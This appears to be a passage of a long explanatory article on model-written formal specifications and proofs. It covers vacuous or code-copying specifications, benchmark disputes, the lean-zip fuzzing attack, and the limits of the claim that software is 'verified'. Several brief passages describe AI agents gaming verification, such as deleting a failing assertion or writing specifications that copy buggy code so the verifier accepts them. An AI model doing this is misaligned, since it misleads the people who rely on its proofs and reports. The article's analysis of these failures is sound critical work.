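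For at least 86% of the problems, one or more of the six models wrote a specification that passed every case, but no single model was reliable. The cases can't rule out faults that no contestant exposed, so some specifications that passed may also be wrong.

### How well models judge the match

Agarwal and colleagues also asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge its own specifications. Of 191 that compiled but failed on at least one case, it approved 49, or 26%. A different model might have done better, since a model that misreads a problem once may misread it the same way again.

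Amster and colleagues think that reading the request biases a judge. A judge that has just read "sort a list" tends to read the specification as describing sorting, and may miss what it leaves out. They therefore have one model translate the specification into English without seeing the request, and another compare the translation with the request.

In one example, the request is to remove the front element of an array. The specification requires the result to equal the array from position 0 up to, but not including, the last position. This looks plausible in symbols, but the blind translation describes the result as "all elements except the last one", and the second model immediately flags that the specification removes the last element instead of the first.

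To test the method, they assembled 3,234 pairs of requests and specifications in four formal languages. They scored each judge by averaging the share of good specifications it approved and the share of faulty ones it caught. Depending on the language, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80% to 84% when it saw the request and specification together, and 88% to 93% with the blind translation. Part of the gain came from a list of harmless wording differences that the judge also received. With the list but no translation, it scored 83% to 89%.

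When the translator saw the request, the judge caught 6 to 9 percentage points fewer of the faulty specifications, which supports the idea that the request biases the reader. But a stronger judge may not need the two-step method. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 91% to 95% when it compared both texts directly, and a version of the two-step method added little once that judge had the list. Amster and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison in which translating model-written mathematical statements back did worse than judging them directly.

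These scores probably overstate how well judges would do on models' own mistakes. Amster and colleagues made most of the faulty pairs by altering correct ones, and in two of the four languages the altered version usually stated the exact opposite of the original, which is easy to spot.

A blind translation could also help people who can't read formal languages. If the shop's owner reads that "the refund is at least zero and at most the amount paid", they can see that most of the policy is missing.

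### Proofs with almost nothing to prove

Some specifications that pass a verifier lack a postcondition. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verified but Vacuous* that "verified" covers three separate questions: whether the verifier accepts the program, whether the proof refers to the specification, and whether the specification matches the request.

The second question arises because some systems put the specification and the program in different files. Suppose a user wants the largest number in a list. One file defines a condition called MaxCorrect, which is true only when the output is the largest number. The other file contains a program that always returns 0. If the program's postcondition doesn't include MaxCorrect, the verifier never checks the output against that condition. It accepts the program after checking only that it finishes and doesn't do anything illegal, such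 as reading past the end of the list.

Vempaty and colleagues reproduced a published method in which a model writes a program in Dafny and a tool converts it to Python. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 for ten programs for each of HumanEval's 164 problems. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those accepted had no postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a separately defined condition. On two harder collections of problems, the share with a postcondition rose to about one in ten, but still fewer than 3% had one that referred to a separately defined condition.

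The likely reason is that the example in the prompt had no postcondition either. It listed expected outputs, which Dafny assumes are correct during the proof and checks only when the program runs. The verifier accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 programs, but 1,519 passed HumanEval's basic tests, so at least 106 of the accepted programs failed them.

Vempaty and colleagues warn that a specification without a reference isn't necessarily empty. For a program that doubles a number, the postcondition that the result equals 2*x* is complete on its own. A program can also refer to a separately defined condition that is always true. The 1.9% figure therefore measures how often the programs followed a particular convention. The 94.7% without any postcondition is stronger evidence that the proofs established little about the outputs.

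Their own system, VCG, rejects any program whose postcondition doesn't refer to the separate specification. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests on one collection of problems, and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed on another. These failures could come from faulty specifications, errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust, or errors in the tests, and the figures don't separate these causes.

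Hidden tests also miss many weak specifications, because a correct program can satisfy a weak specification. In the second collection, 1,316 verified programs passed the hidden tests. Vempaty and colleagues then applied further checks, such as running the postcondition on right and wrong outputs, and only 535 of the programs passed them all.

### Too weak and too strong at once

*Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a model-written specification whose precondition is too strict and whose postcondition is too loose. The specification is for a Java method that switches the case of letters and returns any other character unchanged. The precondition requires the character to lie between "A" and "z" in the computer's ordering of characters. The postcondition requires only that a lower-case letter produce some capital letter.

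| Input | Right output | What the specification allows |
|---|---|---|
| b | B | Any capital letter, such as Q |
| B | b | Any character |
| _ | _ | Any character |
| + | + | Any character, because the precondition excludes "+" |

The precondition is too strong because it excludes characters that the method handles correctly. The postcondition is too weak because it doesn't specify which capital letter to return and doesn't cover the other characters. A program that returns "A" for every input would satisfy this specification.

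Both the precondition and the postcondition need fixing. If only the precondition changed, to allow every character, the program that always returns "A" would still pass. Changing only the postcondition, to give the exact result, would still let a program return "A" for "+". Misu and colleagues therefore score the two separately, so an agent can tell which one to change and whether to strengthen or weaken it.

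The tool Spec-Harness runs the original method on a few inputs to get correct outputs, then alters those outputs. For example, it may change an integer by 1 or 2 or replace it with 0. It uses the verifier to try to prove that the specification accepts or rejects each output, and ignores cases where the verifier can prove neither. It also tests the precondition on valid inputs and on inputs that make the method fail.

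Misu and colleagues used correct and altered outputs to test 14,934 specifications that had already passed a verifier. Six language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had written most of them. Only 35.6% of the specifications accepted at least three-quarters of the correct outputs and rejected at least three-quarters of the altered ones. More than a fifth had no postcondition.

The most extreme results came from Houdini, an older tool that generates conditions from templates and deletes any that the verifier disproves. On one collection, it got 94% of the methods past the verifier, but only 2% had a specification that met the three-quarters standard. The verifier never disproves a precondition, so Houdini kept preconditions that contradicted each other. In 91% of its verified specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition rejected every valid input. Houdini produced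 hundreds of specifications with this fault, which Nair and colleagues also demonstrated with a handwritten example.

The scores are only a rough guide to quality. Two doctoral students rated 100 of the specifications, and their ratings agreed with the three-quarters standard on 67. Most disagreements involved preconditions that rejected valid inputs, which the standard doesn't check directly.

Agents can use the scores to improve their specifications. Misu and colleagues measured the improvement on held-out cases. Codex, running the newer model GPT-6.1 Sol, met the three-quarters standard on 60% of one collection without the scores and 75% with them. On a harder collection, the scores raised its result from 25% to 41%. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 improved from 23% to 28% on the harder collection, though that gain could be due to chance. The share of Claude Code's specifications that passed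 the verifier fell from 68% to 45%, because a stronger postcondition is harder to prove and each agent had only ten tool calls per task.

### Specifications written beside faulty code

Spec-Harness assumes that the existing method is correct. If the method has a bug, a specification that describes the buggy behavior exactly gets a perfect score. This is a problem because people often want a specification to check whether their code is correct.

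In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models contest problems and C programs that people had written to solve them. Of the 1,403 programs, 903 were wrong, and the models weren't told which. A faithful specification should make the verifier reject a wrong program. The table shows how many of the 903 passed anyway, and why.

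| Model | Wrong programs that passed | Specification copied the fault | Specification was too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83 | 48 | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69 | 36 | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 33 | 27 | 6 |

Copying was the main reason that wrong programs passed, but most wrong programs failed, often for a bad reason, such as a specification that was itself wrong or didn't compile. Each model wrote a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the wrong programs, according to Wang and colleagues' tests. The researchers turned off the models' thinking mode, so these results probably understate what the models could do. Their automatic classification also agreed only moderately with people's judgments.

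A pass was still fairly good evidence that a program was right. With GPT-5.5's specifications, 25.2% of the right programs passed and 3.7% of the wrong ones did. In a group with equal numbers of each, about 87% of the programs that passed would be right:

25.2 / (25.2 + 3.7) ≈ 0.87.

A failure was much less informative, because three-quarters of the correct programs also failed. About 44% of the programs that failed in such a group would be correct.

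Reasoning in ordinary language was better at telling correct programs from incorrect ones. GPT-5.5 checked 557 of the programs using HoarePrompt, a method in which the model describes in English what is true at each step of a program and then judges whether the program meets the request. It approved 87.5% of the correct programs and 6.4% of the incorrect ones.

One problem, counting the cells in a diamond-shaped figure, helps explain why models copy code. The figure of order 1 is a single cell, and each higher order adds every cell that shares a side with the previous figure. The program correctly returned 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the program, it used the same formula as the postcondition, and the verifier accepted it immediately. When it was also given the request, it defined the count step by step, adding 4(*n* − 1) cells at order *n*. This definition follows the request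 more closely, but the verifier couldn't prove that it always agrees with the program's formula.

The specification copied from the code passed verification, while the more faithful one failed. If the program had contained the wrong formula, a specification that copied it would have been just as easy to prove. Letting an agent revise its specification until the verifier accepts it therefore favors specifications that copy the code.

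Wang and colleagues had the models work out the conditions from the request before looking at the code. With GPT-5.5, the number of incorrect programs that got a faithful specification rose from 235 to 256. It fell slightly, to 251, when GPT-5.5 then revised its specifications using the verifier's feedback, although revision helped the other two models. On correct programs, revision helped all three.

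### Why CLEVER gives a much higher figure

Recent results look far better on another benchmark, *CLEVER* (2025), which adapts 161 HumanEval problems to Lean. A model has to write a specification, prove it equivalent to an expert's version, write a program and prove the program correct. In the original evaluation, no system completed more than one problem. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, May 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems. The same model succeeded on only 51.1% of the problems in Verus-SpecGym.

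Part of the difference comes from the tasks. HumanEval consists of short functions and dates from 2021, so models have probably seen many of the problems before. Claude also had more chances, because the 98.8% combines three runs, and in the last one it could offer up to four specifications for a problem. The first two runs alone gave 91.3% and 97.5%.

The studies also judged specifications differently. In Verus-SpecGym, a specification failed if it gave one wrong answer on a hidden case. In the CLEVER study, an agent tried to prove the new specification equivalent to the expert's. If it couldn't, it decided whether the new one was still a reasonable reading of the problem. The agent ran on the same model that had written the specification. Sosso and colleagues inspected the agent's work and found its arguments sound, but this method is more lenient than testing against hundreds of hidden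 cases.

Claude met CLEVER's standard, a proof of equivalence, on only 41.6% of the problems. That figure is too low because CLEVER's scoring depends on the expert's version being right, as Ye and colleagues had pointed out, and Sosso and colleagues found faults in 80 of the 161 problems. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted all of these findings.

In 21 of the problems, the expert's version misinterpreted the description. Other faults were mistakes in writing Lean. The most common, in 15 problems, was writing "and" where the specification needed "if … then". For example, suppose a function must return 0 if a list is empty. If the specification instead requires that the list is empty *and* the result is 0, no program can satisfy it for a non-empty list.

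Proving programs correct didn't reveal all these faults, because Claude wrote programs that provably satisfied 34 of the faulty specifications. A proof that two specifications are equivalent can also mislead, because CLEVER's rules count them as equivalent if no program can satisfy either one, which happened twice.

The fairest comparison uses the 80 problems for which the expert's specification was sound. Claude wrote a valid specification for 78 of these and proved 65 equivalent to the expert's, or 81% of the 80. However, this is the best result from several attempts, and the problems were easy.

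For the other 13 valid specifications, Claude and the expert had read the problem differently. Across all of Claude's runs, about half of such differences were about which inputs are allowed, such as what a function should do with an input that the description doesn't clearly permit. Asking Claude to list every reasonable reading raised the number of matches only from 61 to 65. A better model might list more of the readings, but the user would still have to choose one.

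## What stays unspecified in software that has been proved correct?

Verified software can still fail, even if its specification contains no mistakes. The specification may not mention the behaviour that goes wrong, and every proof relies on parts of the computer that nobody has proved correct. In two projects from 2026, agents wrote large proofs about everyday kinds of software, and the details show fairly precisely what the proofs don't cover.

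### A compression library with a round-trip theorem

zlib is a C library for compressing data, and a huge number of programs include it. By February 2026, Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, had used Claude to convert it to Lean with minimal guidance. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) puts the work at about 660 Claude Code sessions. The result, lean-zip, passed zlib's existing tests, and Claude then proved theorems about it.

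The main theorem concerns a round trip. For any data *d* smaller than 1 GB and any compression level *l*,

decompress(compress(*d*, *l*)) = *d*.

In words, if you compress something and then decompress it, you get back exactly what you started with.

Every user wants decompression to return the original data, but a program that returned its input unchanged in both directions would satisfy the theorem too. The theorem doesn't require the compressed data to be any smaller or the program to be fast, though people compare size and speed when they choose a compressor. ImperialViolet (2026) measured four compressors that all return the original data, using 64 MiB of Lean source code, and their decompression speeds differed so much that the chart needed a logarithmic scale.

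The theorem doesn't cover compatibility with other programs either. If lean-zip's compressor and decompressor misread the zlib format in the same way, lean-zip could still recover the original data, but other programs couldn't open its files. Because lean-zip passes zlib's tests, this is unlikely. The theorem also covers decompression only of data that lean-zip compressed. People often decompress files from strangers, and the theorem doesn't determine what happens when one of those files is damaged or malicious.

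Nobody asked for the 1 GB limit. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura explains that the proof used "fuel", a cap on the number of steps a function may take, and that Claude picked a bound large enough to finish the proof. As a result, the guarantee didn't cover a 2 GB video. A version that Lean (2026) presented in June replaces the fixed limit with a maximum output size that the caller chooses. This is a better precondition because the caller can see and set it. It can also protect callers from small malicious files that expand until they fill a computer's memory.

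### An attempt to break lean-zip

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a blogger had a Claude agent attack lean-zip in April 2026. The main method was fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of random or malformed inputs and watching for crashes. The blogger first removed the theorems and documentation, in case evidence that the code had been proved correct made the agent give up.

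The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, making 105,823,818 runs. It also wrote 48 attack files based on past weaknesses in zlib. It found no memory faults in the verified code, meaning no reads or writes outside the memory the code had reserved. Attackers often use such faults to take over a computer.

But the agent did find two bugs elsewhere. One was in the archive reader, the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP files, which no theorem covered. A ZIP file records the size of the compressed data inside it, and the archive reader used that number without checking it. When given a 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), lean-zip tried to allocate more memory than the computer had and crashed. The standard "unzip" program first compares the recorded size with the real one.

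The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses for jobs such as reserving memory. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + *n*. If a file claims the largest size that 64 bits can hold, 2<sup>64</sup> − 1, the sum is

24 + (2<sup>64</sup> − 1) = 2<sup>64</sup> + 23.

A 64-bit number can't hold this size, so it wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves about 23 bytes and reads the file's data past the end of them. The bug was in every version of Lean 4 up to that time, so it affected other Lean programs too.

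Both attacks worked because the archive reader passed the stated size to the runtime without checking it. One comparison with the real file size would have stopped both, but other programs could still have triggered the runtime bug.

The round-trip theorem explains only part of the verified code's clean result. Lean prevents most memory faults in any program written in it, whether or not anyone has proved what the program computes. The agent, which didn't know about the proofs, also attributed the code's safety to Lean's type system. An unproved compression library in Lean might have done just as well, but the experiment didn't test one.

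### How a fuzz test becomes a theorem

lean-zip was a new program. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the startup Theorem that instead proved properties of 123 existing open-source libraries.

The project started from the libraries' fuzz tests in OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software. A fuzz test is a short program that passes a string of bytes to a library. If the library reads XML, a common text format for data, the test might have it read the bytes as an XML document. Nobody has to supply the right answer for any input, because the fuzzer only checks for crashes.

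This makes the test easy to turn into a theorem. A fuzzer runs the test program *T* on whichever inputs *x* it happens to generate and checks that *T* exits normally each time. The theorem makes the same claim about all of them:

for every *x* smaller than 64 MB, *T* run on *x* exits normally.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), exiting normally rules out crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions, which are checks that stop the program if a condition is false. There are more than 2<sup>500,000,000</sup> possible inputs under 64 MB, but the fuzzers that tested lean-zip made fewer than 2<sup>27</sup> runs.

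Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel, the small program that checks each step of a proof, accepted them for 239 fuzz tests. The work took a few weeks. The proofs run to about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction, according to the Russian news site OpenNET (*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, 2026).

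A program that can crash can't be proved crash-free, so attempting the proofs also exposed bugs. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML library. Where Claude had to change the code, the proof covers the repaired version, so people still using the old one get no guarantee.

The theorems also have several stated limits. They concern programs compiled for RISC-V processors, while most laptops and phones use x86 or ARM chips, for which a compiler produces different instructions. The proofs model each program as a single thread running on a simplified Linux with a fixed memory budget. They don't cover faults that occur when several threads run at once, when a program loads other libraries while running, or when the hardware misbehaves. The 123 libraries have 239 tests, about two each, so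 an application that calls a function the tests don't call, or calls a tested function with different settings, could still crash.

### Why nobody had to decide what the libraries should do

Almost nobody wants an XML library to crash, so Anthropic and Theorem could produce hundreds of specifications without asking the developers of 123 libraries what their software is for. By specifying that the libraries should not crash, they avoided deciding what each one should compute.

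However, the property is very weak. A library that reported every XML document as empty would satisfy it, unless the fuzz test contained an assertion about the result. Some fuzz tests do contain such assertions. For example, the test for a compression library might compress some data, decompress it and assert that nothing has changed, in which case the theorem also covers the round trip. An agent could in principle get past a failed assertion by deleting it, so somebody should read the agent's repairs.

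Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* reports a similar theorem about Binder, which Android apps use to exchange messages. For every input, the code that reads a message returns either a valid object or an error, and never stops abruptly. The theorem doesn't determine which messages should return an error.

Many serious bugs don't cause crashes. A password-reset link that still works a year later is a logic bug, which means the software breaks an implicit rule about how it should behave. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) points out that these bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic tried four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best. A proof could rule out the reset-link bug on every input, but only after somebody specified that the link should work once.

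Two smaller parts of the Anthropic project did specify what a program should compute, but in both cases those decisions had already been made. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows RFC 1950, the published standard for the zlib format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that the interpreter matches a formal description of the behavior of CPython, the standard implementation.

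According to OpenNET, the interpreter and CPython gave the same result on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random programs. They differed on at least 850 or so, all known edge cases. The proof couldn't show whether the formal description of CPython was correct, so running the two side by side was a sensible way to check.

### Where proved software still fails

The parts that a proof assumes to be right are called its trusted base. The Ethereum Foundation lists them for a set of Lean proofs about SP1, a system for proving that a program ran correctly. The list includes the formal description of the processor, the tools that translated that description and SP1's rules into Lean, the theorem statements, and any axioms. Anyone who runs a program written in Lean must also trust Lean's runtime, which contained the memory fault found in the lean-zip attack.

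Failures in proved software mostly have one of three causes.

| Cause | Example | Why the proof missed it |
|---|---|---|
| A property nobody stated | lean-zip's archive reader crashed on a false file size | No theorem covered the archive reader |
| A wrong model of the environment | The CompCert compiler used numbers too large for the processor's instructions | The formal description of the processor left out the size limit |
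| A fault in the trusted base | Lean's runtime reserved about 23 bytes for a huge file | The proof assumed that the runtime worked |

Strictly speaking, the model of the environment is also part of the trusted base, but it is useful to treat it separately from the components because fixing an error in it means correcting a description rather than repairing or replacing a component.

The CompCert example comes from the 2011 Csmith study by Xuejun Yang and colleagues, *Finding and understanding bugs in C compilers*. CompCert is a C compiler whose creators proved that the code it produces does what the source code specifies. Csmith found wrong-code bugs in the front end, which reads the source code and which the proof didn't cover at the time. It found none in the proved part that optimizes the program, although all the other compilers had bugs in that part. The oversized numbers were a separate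 problem, and that failure wasn't silent because the assembler, the next tool in the chain, rejected them.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified systems that spread their work over several computers. None were in the protocols that the systems' creators had proved correct. Eleven were in the code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. In one system, a server that had been offline for a while could crash when it came back, because the list of requests it had missed was too long for the space for incoming messages. The proof didn't cover this case because it assumed that messages arrive whole.

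The environment can include people and their procedures. In April 2026, KelpDAO, a cryptocurrency project, lost $292 million through its bridge, which moves assets between blockchains. Runtime Verification, a formal verification company, reports that every audited component on the blockchain did exactly what its specification required. The attackers had compromised the operations around those components. An audit is weaker than a proof, but a proof that covered only the same components would not have prevented the loss.

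Proving properties of the compiled program, as Anthropic and Theorem did, reduces the trusted base. A compiler bug can't invalidate the proof, because the proof is about the code the compiler produced. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes doing this for a complete Linux program on x86, which is much more common than RISC-V but has instructions that are harder to model. The method works for programs from many languages and compilers, so a mistake in the processor model needs fixing only once.

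### What "verified" should mean

Two critiques from autumn 2026 accept that AI-written proofs are useful but object to how people describe them.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) responds to a post by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code. Cherny had asked Opus 5.5 to formalize a software kit for building agents, mostly in Lean, and a couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for Runtime Verification, agree that the bugs were real. But they worry that a language model in such a run writes a formal description of the program and then proves things about that description, which may not match the program.

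One example is etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several computers and uses a published method called Raft to make them agree. When researchers asked Claude for a formal description of etcd's version of Raft, it essentially reproduced the one in the original Raft paper. This description passed every check but had little to do with etcd. Formal descriptions written by leading models scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for matching the real code.

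Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating the program with a fixed set of rules instead of a language model, so that one repair corrects every similar mistake. Differential testing of the description against the program takes less work. They also warn about specifications that leave too much out, which researchers have found to be common. Their employer sells formal verification, so they have an interest in arguing that it still needs experts, but the etcd result comes from other people.

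This objection mostly doesn't apply to the no-crash proofs, because they concern the compiled program and not Claude's reading of the source code. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, thinks this solves only a small part of the problem. The descriptions of the processor and of Linux are still large, and somebody has to check that they match the real processor and the real Linux.

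Keles argues more broadly that a proof is harder for other people to check than a bug report. Anyone can run the program on the reported input and see it fail, but to trust a proof, people have to check its definitions, and a mistake in one of them can make the result worthless. Readers used to rely on peer review and on years of other researchers building on the work, but even CompCert and seL4, which had both, turned out to have bugs. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, far too much to review in that way.

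Keles therefore wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and to specify which properties of which code they have verified. For lean-zip, that would mean saying "we proved that decompression reverses compression for data under 1 GB", which gives readers no reason to trust the archive reader. Keles acknowledges that the Anthropic announcement did state its limits.

A dispute over cryptographic libraries suggests that the wording matters in practice. In February 2026, Symbolic Software (2026) published five new vulnerabilities in libraries from Cryspen, under headings that included "We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code". Cryspen responded with a post about the strengths and limits of formal verification. A list of the proved properties would have shown users beforehand which parts of the libraries still needed testing.

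### What the proofs achieved

The proved parts still did very well in the tests of CompCert, the distributed systems and lean-zip. People may tend to prove the tidiest parts of a program and leave out the messy code that handles files and networks, which would make proofs look more effective than they are. This tendency can't explain the CompCert result, because the optimizers in the other compilers did have bugs. It also explains the lean-zip result poorly, because lean-zip itself failed in the code that reads a size from a file header, which is surely an easier task than compressing data.

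Attempting a proof is also a good way to find bugs, as Category Labs found with Monad. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Opus 5.5 copy functions from CPython into Lean line by line. To address the problem Tolmach and Klaus describe, they tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before anyone tried to prove anything about it. A second agent then had to approve the work. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, and agents had covered 16% of CPython.

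The work produced 418 bug reports. Many came from cases that Python's manual hardly discusses, such as an object changing a dictionary during a lookup for that object.

About 55 of the reported bugs can crash Python or corrupt its memory, which few people would consider correct behaviour. Most of the others are minor. Python has no precise written definition, and in practice the language is whatever CPython does, so for some of these reports Python's developers will first have to decide what the right behaviour is.
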